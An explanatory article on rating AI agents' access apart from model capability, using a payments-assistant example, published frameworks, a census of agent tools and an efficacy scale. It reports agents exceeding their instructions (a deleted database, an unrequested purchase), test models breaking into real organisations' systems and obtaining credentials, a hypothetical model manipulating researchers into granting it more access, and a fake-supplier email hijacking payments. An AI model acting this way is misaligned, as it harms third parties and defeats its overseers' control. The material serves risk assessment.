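# Access and capability as separate factors in the risk of AI agents

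## What access and capability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions through tools over several steps, not only to produce text. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and puts out text, and it cannot act without other software. When the model writes a line in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs (for example, an invoice search and the number 4471), ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. Many developers now offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which makes it easier to connect one model to many systems.

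An agent's effects therefore depend on both what its model can do and what people have connected it to. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people might lose control of AI systems and how to prepare for it, work on that risk has concentrated on what models can do and tend to do. Whether to rate access separately is a practical question, because whoever approves an agent needs to know whether its tools, permissions and network reach add a risk that tests of the model would miss, and whether cutting them back makes the agent safer.

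### One model in three settings

For example, a company could run an accounts assistant on the same model in three settings. In setting A, it only drafts text in a chat window. In setting B, it reads a mailbox and writes entries to a test copy of the ledger. In setting C, it reads the mailbox, writes to the live ledger and releases up to 50 payments a day of up to $10,000 each.

Suppose the same model makes the same mistake in each setting, misplacing a decimal point and reading a $900 invoice as $9,000. In setting A, a bookkeeper sees a wrong figure in a draft. In setting B, the test ledger has a wrong entry that nobody relies on. In setting C, the company pays a supplier ten times what it owes, and if the fault recurs, the limits allow up to $500,000 to leave the account in a day.

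*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) models an agent as four parts: the language model, the tools, the environment in which they run, and the authority the agent holds.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the same | the same | the same |
| Tools | none | mailbox reader, ledger writer | mailbox reader, ledger writer, payment release |
| Environment | chat window | mailbox, test ledger | mailbox, live ledger, bank account |
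| Authority | reply to the user | read mail, write test entries | read mail, write live entries, pay up to $10,000, 50 times a day |

Everything below the first row is access.

### Affordance, permission, capability, propensity

Access has two components, affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a payment system. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. In an example from the *Playbook*, a system cannot post on a social media site if it can reach the site and read posts but lacks permission to publish, or if it has permission but no connection to the site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives other examples of permissions, including executing code, initiating financial transactions and opening accounts online. It lists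 them beside criticality, the importance of the systems an agent deals with. The test ledger and the live one differ mainly in criticality, since the assistant does the same thing to both.

A limit restricts an agent's access only if something other than the model enforces it. If the bank's software rejects any payment above $10,000, the limit is part of the assistant's access. If the limit appears only in the assistant's written instructions, the assistant can still make a $12,000 payment, and only the model's tendency to follow instructions prevents it from doing so. The *Playbook* describes two such incidents. One AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions told it not to modify the code, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without asking when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Both agents were able to do more than their instructions allowed,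 so anyone rating an agent should count every action the connected systems will accept.

Model capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and has suitable tools, while propensity is what a system tends to do. A chatbot that refuses to write abusive text has a propensity not to write it, but if a user can trick it into writing the text, it has the capability. Spotting a forged invoice depends on the accounts assistant's capability, but whether it holds back a payment to query a doubtful invoice also depends on its propensity.

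Capability and propensity are hard to measure. A single demonstration proves that a system can do something, but testers cannot prove that it can't, however many attempts fail. To establish a propensity, they have to observe the system across a representative sample of an enormous range of situations. The *Playbook* adds that researchers do not agree on which capabilities would allow a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. It proposes acting meanwhile on factors outside the model (where people deploy a system, its affordances and its permissions), because officials can inspect and change those now. This is a practical reason to examine access first, and it leaves open how much of the risk access explains.

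### Other meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" has another meaning in computer security, which causes confusion. There, a capability is a token that authorizes the program holding it to use a particular file or service. The credential that lets the assistant release payments in setting C could be a capability in this sense. A security engineer who proposes removing an agent's capabilities is proposing to remove its access, which would leave the model's abilities unchanged.

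Some governance frameworks use "capability" to mean an action that a system can carry out with its tools. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) do this in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework for organisations that deploy agents. Their list of capabilities includes running code, managing files and "business transactions", which covers processing payments within authorised limits. It also includes planning, which is much closer to model capability as defined above. They class the parts of an agent, including the language model, as affordances, which nearly reverses the usual vocabulary. When they write that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, they are largely describing wider access. By their definition, the assistant gains a capability between settings B and C, although the model has not changed.

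Technical work on agent security increasingly uses "capability" to mean access. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses "capability surface" for the resources on a host computer that an agent may affect, such as files, processes and network connections. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) is about limiting which tools an agent sees.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

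*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI auditing organisation Apollo Research, relates access to capability by distinguishing three sets of things a system could do.

Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever obtain them. For example, a trained system in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, even though it cannot do so until someone loads and runs it.

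Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now, with the affordances it has. If a system has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability of that system but not a contextual one.

A system's reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. With a web browser, it could find an online calculator and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is one of its reachable capabilities.

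Notation can make the relation between the sets exact, though Sharkey and colleagues give no formula. Let K(m, a) be the set of everything a system built on model m can do with access a.

- The contextual set is K(m, a) for the access the system has today.
- The absolute set combines K(m, a′) for every access a′ that anyone could conceivably provide.
- The reachable set combines K(m, a′) over a smaller collection, N(m, a), which contains the present access and any that model m could get to by starting from it.

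It follows that the contextual set lies inside the reachable set, and the reachable set inside the absolute set.

Releasing a payment is an absolute capability of the accounts assistant in all three settings, since the model could do it if connected to the bank. It is a contextual capability only in setting C. Setting B is less clear. Suppose a colleague emailed the live ledger's password to the shared mailbox, and the tool that writes to the test copy accepts the address of any ledger on the same server. The model could then write to the live ledger from setting B if it can find the email, recognize how the password could be used, and give the tool the live ledger's address. A weaker model with the same access might not manage any of these steps.

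### Why "orthogonal" is only partly right

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and available affordances as "orthogonal", meaning that either can change without the other, and recommend more auditing as either increases. While a model trains on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, even though all it can do at the time is output predictions about that text. Connecting a finished model to the internet enlarges its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

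No experiment supports the second half of this, but none is needed, because the absolute set already covers every hypothetical affordance and granting a real one cannot add to it. The paper's distinction is less clear in one case. It counts prompts and retrieval databases (collections of documents the system can look things up in) as parts of the system, and warns that changing them can change absolute capabilities, since a model with no skill in attacking computers may acquire some by reading the manual for an attack tool. An agent with a mailbox or a browser chooses some of what it reads, so whether a manual it finds counts as access or as capability is a matter of convention. An assessor should settle on one answer before comparing agents.

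The reachable set already presents a more serious difficulty. N(m, a) depends on the model as well as on the starting access, because a more capable model can gain more from the same starting access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate the researchers into giving it more access, such as an internet connection. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable ones are dangerously large. Setting A of the accounts assistant is similar, since the assistant's only affordance is a bookkeeper who reads what it writes and can act on it.

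They see a second way that capability can lead to access. Highly capable systems are expensive to build and attract thieves, and may also be better at copying themselves out of the computers that hold them. Either event would give a system access that nobody chose to grant. They therefore expect capability and affordances to become positively correlated at high levels of capability, which seems to conflict with the word "orthogonal" a page earlier. The two statements can both hold if capability and affordances are defined independently but correlated in real systems. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) distinguishes deployment audits, which guard against affordances that people deliberately grant too freely, from security audits, which guard against affordances that systems acquire by accident.

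So the framework included from the start the objection that a capable model can turn narrow access into wide effects. An assessor can therefore use a list of tools and permissions to describe the contextual set fairly well, but the list may badly understate the reachable set. The size of the gap depends on the model, and in 2023 the only evidence behind the framework on this point was a thought experiment.

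### Three meanings of "separate"

Much of the disagreement over whether access and capability are separate comes from the word, which can carry three different claims.

The mildest claim is that access and capability differ by definition. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced models, already treats them this way. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, with skill in using tools under capabilities and access to tools under affordances. But the original meaning of "affordance" depended on capability. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and *Affordances* (McGrenere and Ho, 2000) explains that he held such an offer to exist only relative to what a particular actor can do. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) applied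 that relational sense to the design of technology, with the example of a cat door that affords passage to a cat but not to Gaver. Writers on AI mostly use the word for what the environment provides, regardless of what the actor can do, which lets them list affordances without first testing the model. Published scales that score an agent's efficacy, its power to cause changes in its environment, as a separate dimension show how far assessors can separate access from capability in practice.

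A stronger claim is that people can change access without changing capability, and the reverse. The three settings of the accounts assistant rely on this, and experiments can test its consequences by giving one model more or fewer tools or by giving different models the same tools. Older automated systems, which have wide access and almost no intelligence, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Records of agents in ordinary use are less helpful. The *Playbook* predicts growing economic and strategic pressure to give more capable systems wider access. Where companies give in to it, the agents with the best models will also have the most permissions, so comparing agents' accident rates would not show how much of the difference came from capability and how much from access.

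The strongest claim is that access and capability each contribute to risk without affecting the other. This can fail in two ways. First, capability can enlarge access, as in the terminal example, so evidence about models that widen their own access is directly relevant. The *Playbook* relies on limiting access but concedes that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more or get around the limits. Second, the effect of one factor can depend on the level of the other. A better model in setting A writes better drafts but still cannot release a payment. In setting C, the same improvement might prevent the decimal error and, if the model's propensities were bad, help it hide a fraudulent payment among fifty genuine ones. Any method that combines access and capability in one estimate has to account for this interaction, and simply adding two scores does not. Protective measures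 also interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that restricting access may reduce the burden on monitoring, while the failure of one critical barrier can open a route to harm that improvements elsewhere cannot close.

Access could fail this last test and still be a risk factor in its own right. Setting C is more dangerous than setting A for any model that sometimes makes mistakes, whether or not the model seeks more access than it has.

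## Listing what an agent can reach

An assessment of access starts with an inventory of the resources an agent can reach and the actions it can take on each. Together, these actions make up the agent's action space. The inventory for the accounts assistant in setting A has one entry, since it can only write to a bookkeeper. An agent with a web browser has a short list of tools but a very long list of possible actions, so an assessor has to decide which list to write down. Either list may also be wrong. In the summer of 2026, three leading AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered outside organisations' systems over internet connections that should not have existed.

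### A census of published tools

Many developers publish their tools for agents openly, so outsiders can see what kinds of access agents are offered. They distribute the tools in MCP servers, small programs that often contain several tools and usually connect an agent to one outside system, such as a calendar or a database. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

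Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for self-described MCP servers that at least one user had starred. Stein then added servers from Smithery, a registry of agent tools, for a total of 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and using a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to filter out entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, Stein kept the 19,388 servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools.

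The language model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. It also classed each server as narrow-purpose if it connects to a limited environment, such as one company's service, or general-purpose if it opens an unrestricted one, such as the web or a whole computer. Stein gives an example of each combination:

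| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | search for event tickets | work through biomedical research questions | send cryptocurrency |
| General-purpose | search the internet | check any website for accessibility | operate a computer with mouse clicks |

Experts labelled samples by hand, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time for a tool's direct effect and 72% of the time for whether a server was narrow or general.

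To estimate the stakes of an agent's actions, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then matched the task to an occupation. O\*NET asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and scores each occupation from 0 to 100. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Because the score describes a whole occupation, it can be far off for a particular tool. It can be too high for medical tools, which Stein found help with processing images but not with authorising prescriptions, although doctors' work includes both. It can also be too low, since a browser tool matched to software work may give an agent access to a bank account.

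Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools for operating browsers and computers. All general-purpose tools together grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved action tools.

Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems, but finance has more high-stakes tools than this pattern would predict. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold growth in all published tools over the same period, so it does not by itself show that developers were shifting towards payments.

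Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the study counts each download, or installation, as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads files and three that change them, installing it adds three uses to the action total, even if the agent only ever reads. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and connectors built in by chatbot companies, and Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect developers trying tools out. On NPM, one of the two software registries that supplied the data, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a handful of browser tools could produce much of the trend.

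The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things, but weak evidence about how often agents use them. It also cannot show which models use the tools or with what permissions. An assessor rating a single agent will learn more from Stein's categories than from the totals. The assessor can quickly sort the agent's tools into those that read and those that change things. Identifying the general-purpose tools also shows where a list of tools will be least informative.

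### Listing tools or listing actions

A list of tools is easy to compile, because the software that runs the agent needs one anyway, but it can be a poor guide to what the agent can do. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if it has the user's login, or through a code tool if it has the right access token. An assessor who looked only for a Drive tool would miss the other two routes.

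Khoo and colleagues listed actions rather than tools when they drew up the Agentic Risk and Capability framework at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They argue that many tools do the same job, such as the four rival web search services they name, while one tool can allow many different actions. For example, GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read proposed code changes and also make its own. Rules written for each tool would multiply quickly and soon be out of date.

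The framework's list has thirteen entries in three groups. The cognitive group covers planning, delegating work to other agents and choosing tools, which are mostly about the model. The interaction group covers conversing with people, handling images and sound, publishing official statements without human oversight, transacting business, searching the internet, operating a computer through its screen, and calling other systems through programming interfaces. The operational group covers running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings. Developers declare on a form which entries apply to their agent, and a central team checks the forms. In the worked examples, a research assistant has three entries and an agent that builds web apps has seven.

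A list this short makes agents easy to compare but omits detail about what each action affects. "Managing files and data" includes both reading a record and deleting it, in a test ledger or a live one. On this list, settings B and C of the accounts assistant differ only in that C can transact business. The list does not show the switch from the test ledger to the live one, even though that switch is what makes a wrong entry matter.

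In discussing how people might lose control of AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three factors in the environment where a system operates: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the connected systems, and it is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. "Access" has a narrower meaning there than it does here. It covers affordances, including personal conversations with users as well as internet connections and tools, but not permissions.

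If conversations count as a channel, setting A stays on the list, even though an inventory of its tools would be blank. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a system can gain access as well as whether it already has access, so their factors also cover capabilities the system could reach.

A useful inventory entry states an action, the thing acted on, how critical that thing is, any limit on the action, and what enforces that limit. For setting C, a good entry would be "releases payments from the company's main bank account, up to $10,000 each and 50 a day, enforced by the bank's software", and a poor one would be "payment tool". Scoring the entries is a separate step.

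### When declared and actual access differ

Most inventories start with developers' own descriptions. Stein took tool descriptions from developers' documentation, and developers fill in the Singapore forms about their own systems. Checking these descriptions against the running system is a separate task, and in 2026 several companies found that nobody had done it properly.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the best documented case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a computer in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines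 were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

Models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published software online that ran on 15 outside systems.

An inventory based on what Anthropic believed would have listed a fictional network with nothing critical in it. Because it was wrong about the network connection, it would also have omitted every system on the public internet that would respond, and any permissions a model could pick up there. Before publishing software, one model opened an account with a public registry, which gave it a permission nobody had listed.

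The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw. By the next day, Anthropic had identified all three incidents. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not detected anything either.

The review covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, but it missed others that also had a connection. A later assessment by Anthropic describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, among the missed runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, for traces of internet use such as public network addresses. This search relied much less on assumptions about which environments had internet access,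 and it found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its view of how much the false statement in the instructions explained the models' behaviour. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that one model mostly kept going when researchers altered the record to make the connection to the real internet more obvious. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On this account, the harm required both an open connection and a model willing to use it.

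Meta disclosed its case in early August. According to ComplexDiscovery, a spokesperson for Irregular said that it arose from the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had reported the week before. If so, the internet connection was again wrongly thought to be closed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds OpenAI to the companies whose models compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. That incident was separate from the breakout that prompted Anthropic's review. All three companies blamed a misconfiguration.

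Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in what it calls a few interactions. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm did not give the total number of incidents. The three companies compete with one another, but they had bought tests from the same supplier. An assessor who copies a supplier's description of an environment will also repeat any mistakes in it.

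An accurate list of what an agent can reach is not always enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately connected it. Still, the testers knew about the connection, so they could have planned for it.

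Anthropic says two checks would have helped expose the fault sooner: validating every path to the internet before a test begins, and monitoring the logs while it runs. An assessor can do the first by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. If the connection succeeds, the agent can reach the internet. A failed attempt leaves some doubt, as a failed capability test does, but when testing access the assessor can also read the network's rules.

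Starting with access is practical because officials can inspect it now, but only if they examine the running system. Asking the developers would not have helped in these cases, because they were wrong about what their agents could reach.

### The confused deputy

Even a correct inventory can miss a route to harm, because it lists what an agent can do but not who might direct it. The programmer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which customers ran on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one named the billing file. That customer had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

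The compiler stayed within its permissions, but it wrongly used them to carry out a request from someone who had no authority over the billing records. Hardy proposed using capabilities in the security sense, which are tokens that grant access to specific resources. A customer who wanted output in a file would have to supply a token for it, and no customer would have had one for the billing records.

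An agent that reads messages from strangers can become a confused deputy too. In setting C, someone posing as a supplier could email the shared mailbox to say that future payments should go to a new account. The sender has no authority over the company's money, but the assistant does. The model receives the email in the same input as the company's instructions, so unless other software intervenes, only the model's judgement separates the two.

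Stein also argues that an agent is more likely to meet malicious instructions if it reads the open web, and that it can carry them out only if it has tools to act. The danger in setting C therefore comes from combining the mailbox and the payment tool, and an assessor who reviews the tools one at a time could easily approve both. The inventory should also record whose words can reach the agent, to catch such combinations.

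### The inventory for settings A, B and C

The table includes the two weaknesses already supposed for setting B, the emailed password and the ledger tool that accepts other ledgers' addresses.

| Setting | Resource | What the assistant can do | Criticality | Limit, and what enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bookkeeper, through a chat window | Send drafts | Low if the bookkeeper checks them | No tools connected |
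| B and C | Shared mailbox | Read all messages, including any passwords in them | Medium | Reading only, enforced by the mail server |
| B | Test ledger | Write entries | Low | None needed |
| B | Live ledger | Write entries, using the emailed password | High | None once the assistant has the password |
| C | Live ledger | Write entries | High | Entries only, enforced by the ledger software |
| C | Company bank account | Release payments | High | $10,000 each, 50 a day, enforced by the bank |

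In setting A, the assistant receives only what the bookkeeper writes or pastes in. In settings B and C, anyone who knows the mailbox address can also send it messages.

Stein's study includes a scale for payment tools that runs from 0, for no payment function, to 4, for direct control over execution. Setting A would be at 0. Setting B would be at 1, the level for viewing payment information, because the mailbox contains invoices. Setting C would be at 3, because the assistant pays through an outside service, the bank's. The scale separates the three settings, but setting B would be at 1 with or without a route to the live ledger.

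Each limit in the table needs a test. For the bank's limit, the assessor can try to send $10,001 to another of the company's own accounts and confirm that the bank refuses. Access to the live ledger in setting B is harder to find. A developer filling in a form would probably leave it out, because the tool's description mentions only the test copy and the password is in somebody's email. To find it, the assessor has to search the mailbox for credentials and then try to make a harmless entry in the live ledger with the tool meant for the test copy.

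## Rating an agent's impact on published scales

An inventory describes each agent individually, but a company with dozens of agents also has to compare them, which is easier on a common scale. Some published scales score an agent's effect on the world separately, others treat it as part of the agent's autonomy, and a few deliberately leave it out. The most detailed separate score is the six-level efficacy scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

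### Why efficacy has its own scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and settled on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how elaborate the agent's goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. Each property has levels from 0 to 5.

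They found efficacy in all seven definitions, and they hold that anything unable to influence an environment is not an agent. They also score it because they want safeguards to be proportionate to risk, and the other three properties leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The two could run on the same model, pursue equally complex goals and know about the same range of subjects.

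Autonomy is the closest match, since the second adviser also acts without asking anyone. But a system can be autonomous when little is at stake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy level to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to a Claude model that can operate a computer. Their view of autonomy also depends on efficacy, since they consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and reliably aligned.

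### How the matrix works

An assessor reaches an efficacy level by making two judgements. The first is how much the agent can change within its environment:

- **Observation only:** the agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it.
- **Constrained:** the agent has few actions, or its actions have small effects that are usually local and temporary.
- **Intermediate:** the agent can make substantial, lasting changes, often to several parts of the environment.
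- **Comprehensive:** the agent can reshape the environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it.

Second, the rater judges what kind of environment the agent acts in. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent acts on tangible objects with no human in between. The changes persist and may be irreversible.

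The matrix combines the two judgements:

| | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve E.5 for systems such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure. They rate four existing systems:

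| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Main reason for the efficacy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | Acts only inside a game whose rules it cannot change |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | Influences what people think and decide, but cannot act online |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | Works mostly through people, but can also operate software directly |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | Moves among other road users, with effects that are hard or impossible to reverse |

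The order is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the scale works, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the systems and rated them themselves. The four systems differ in both model and access. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the closest pair, but Claude has both a better model and tools, so the step from E.2 to E.3 does not show how much the tools add. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect one model's profile to vary greatly with its tools and environment. They could have illustrated this by also rating Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools switched off.

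### Placing settings A, B and C

In setting A, the accounts assistant drafts text that a bookkeeper may act on. This is a constrained effect in a mediated environment, so setting A is at E.2, the same level as ChatGPT-3.5.

Setting B is at E.1 because the assistant makes small changes to a test ledger that the company can reset, and reading the mailbox is only observation. It ranks below setting A, although counting tools would reverse the order, since B has two and A has none. The ranking is reasonable because a mistake in a draft in setting A can reach the real accounts if the bookkeeper misses it, while nobody relies on the test ledger.

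The E.1 rating is only as reliable as the inventory it is based on. If the assessor finds the emailed password and the route to the live ledger, the rating rises to E.2 or E.3, because the assistant can alter records that people use to make decisions.

Setting C is much harder to place. It isn't simulated, and it isn't mediated either, because the bank pays without a person in between. A payment doesn't involve a tangible object, so it fails the first part of the definition of a physical environment, but it fits the second part, since money that has left the account may never come back. The level of impact is also unclear. The assistant has only three kinds of action, which suggests "constrained", but it can send out $500,000 a day, which suggests "intermediate".

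| Setting C | If the assessor picks "mediated" | If the assessor picks "physical" |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate | E.3 | E.4 |

Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same payment agent as low as a chatbot without tools or as high as a self-driving car. The Claude rating suggests E.3, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treated direct action through software as an addition to a mostly mediated environment. But that judgement was about one system and does not follow from their definitions. Their example of an adviser that executes trades is hard to rate for the same reason.

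This gap affects a large share of agents in business, which change records, send messages and move money without touching anything physical. An assessor could close it by redefining the third column as "direct", meaning the agent's actions take effect outside a simulation with no human in between, whether in software or in the physical world. Setting C would then be at E.3 or E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether their state persists, whether actions can be reversed and what the consequences are for others. These criteria support the change because none of them requires a physical object.

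### What the numbers assume

Outside the observation-only row, the matrix follows a simple rule, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not state it. Let i be the level of impact, numbered from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), and let e be the environment, numbered from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical). Then:

efficacy level = i + e − 1

For example, an agent with intermediate impact in a physical environment gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

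Under the rule, one step up in either impact or environment always offsets one step down in the other. E.3 therefore covers three very different agents: one that controls a simulation almost completely, one that has a substantial effect through people, and one that has a small effect on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the last two get the same rating, to show that the environment can amplify limited capabilities. The first agent's rating is harder to defend because it places an agent with full control of a sealed game above ChatGPT-3.5, although they later write that agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls.

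Adding the two ranks also means that extra control raises the score by the same amount in almost every case. Moving from constrained to comprehensive impact adds two levels whether the agent is in a game or a power station, even though the extra control could do far more harm in the power station. The only exception is the observation-only row, where an agent that cannot change anything gets zero in any environment. No environment sets the score to zero in this way, so an agent that can change anything scores at least E.1, however little its environment matters.

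The observation-only row is also less useful than it looks, because few agents belong in it. An agent that only reads documents usually reports what it finds to someone. Once that person can act on the report, the agent is having an effect in a mediated environment, so a search assistant would be at E.2 or above.

The matrix doesn't measure scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy", but neither the rows nor the columns include the number of users. They don't include the bank's limit in setting C either. Cutting that limit from $10,000 to $100 per payment would reduce the possible daily loss from $500,000 to $5,000, but the matrix has no rule for whether that is enough to move the agent down a row.

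Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge much of this. They describe the levels as heuristics that apply before anyone has studied the particular system, and they call for closer analysis of each system and the sector where it operates. They also say that the weights of the three environments may need adjusting, and that adding speed, scale and thresholds for reversibility could improve the matrix. An assessor can reasonably use the matrix to decide which agents to examine first, but it is too coarse to justify approving one agent at E.2 and rejecting another at E.3.

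### Efficacy is not a pure measure of access

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy depends on the environment and on the agent's capabilities within it, which they describe as the control it can exercise over outcomes. They suggest that this control could be quantified by "empowerment", a mathematical measure of an agent's influence over what it will later perceive. Including capabilities is a problem for an assessor who wants to rate access separately, because a more capable model can control more with the same tools. In the notation used earlier, their efficacy describes K(m, a), everything the system can do with model m and access a, but the assessor wants a score for a alone.

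Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings depend more on access than their definition does. AlphaGo plays Go far better than a beginner's program, so it has much more control over who wins. Both programs have the same access, since they can only place stones on the board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of the game but still rate it as constrained, because it cannot change the rules. The beginner's program would presumably get the same rating for the same reason. Their explanations for the other three systems also mostly concern what each system is connected to.

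An assessor can make the scale measure access more cleanly by choosing the row as if the model were fully competent and recording the model's actual ability elsewhere. In setting C, the row would then depend on which payments the bank will accept, even if the present model can't fill in a payment form reliably. This also keeps the rating from going out of date whenever the company upgrades the model. This method doesn't account for access that a capable model might obtain later, which belongs to the reachable set.

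### Impact as part of agency or autonomy

Older schemes include something like efficacy but define it differently. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent. One is "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human stepping in. The others are the ability to meet a goal without detailed instructions, behaviour directed at an objective, and long-term planning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, adopted the same four characteristics as a loose description of what it covers.

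Directness is easy to rate in setting C, because a payment that the bank makes without human approval is direct whether or not it counts as physical. But it measures only whether a human stands between the agent and the effect, not how much depends on the action. Chan and colleagues themselves say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness. They give the example of factory robots, many of which are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

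The efficacy matrix also overlaps with the autonomy scale, because it partly depends on whether the environment is mediated, meaning that a human stands between the agent and the world. Suppose the company changes setting C so that a bookkeeper must approve each payment. The assistant's autonomy falls, and its environment becomes mediated, so its efficacy may fall too. If the assessor then adds the two scores, the same safeguard will count twice.

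*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "environmental complexity" as how complex the environments are in which a system can achieve its goal. In the paper's example, a program that can play any board game expertly has more of it than one that can play only chess. This mostly reflects the model's skill rather than its access, so a strong model with no outside connections could score highly. The paper also separates agency from physicality, noting that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. Physical consequences, as with a driverless car, can still raise the risk.

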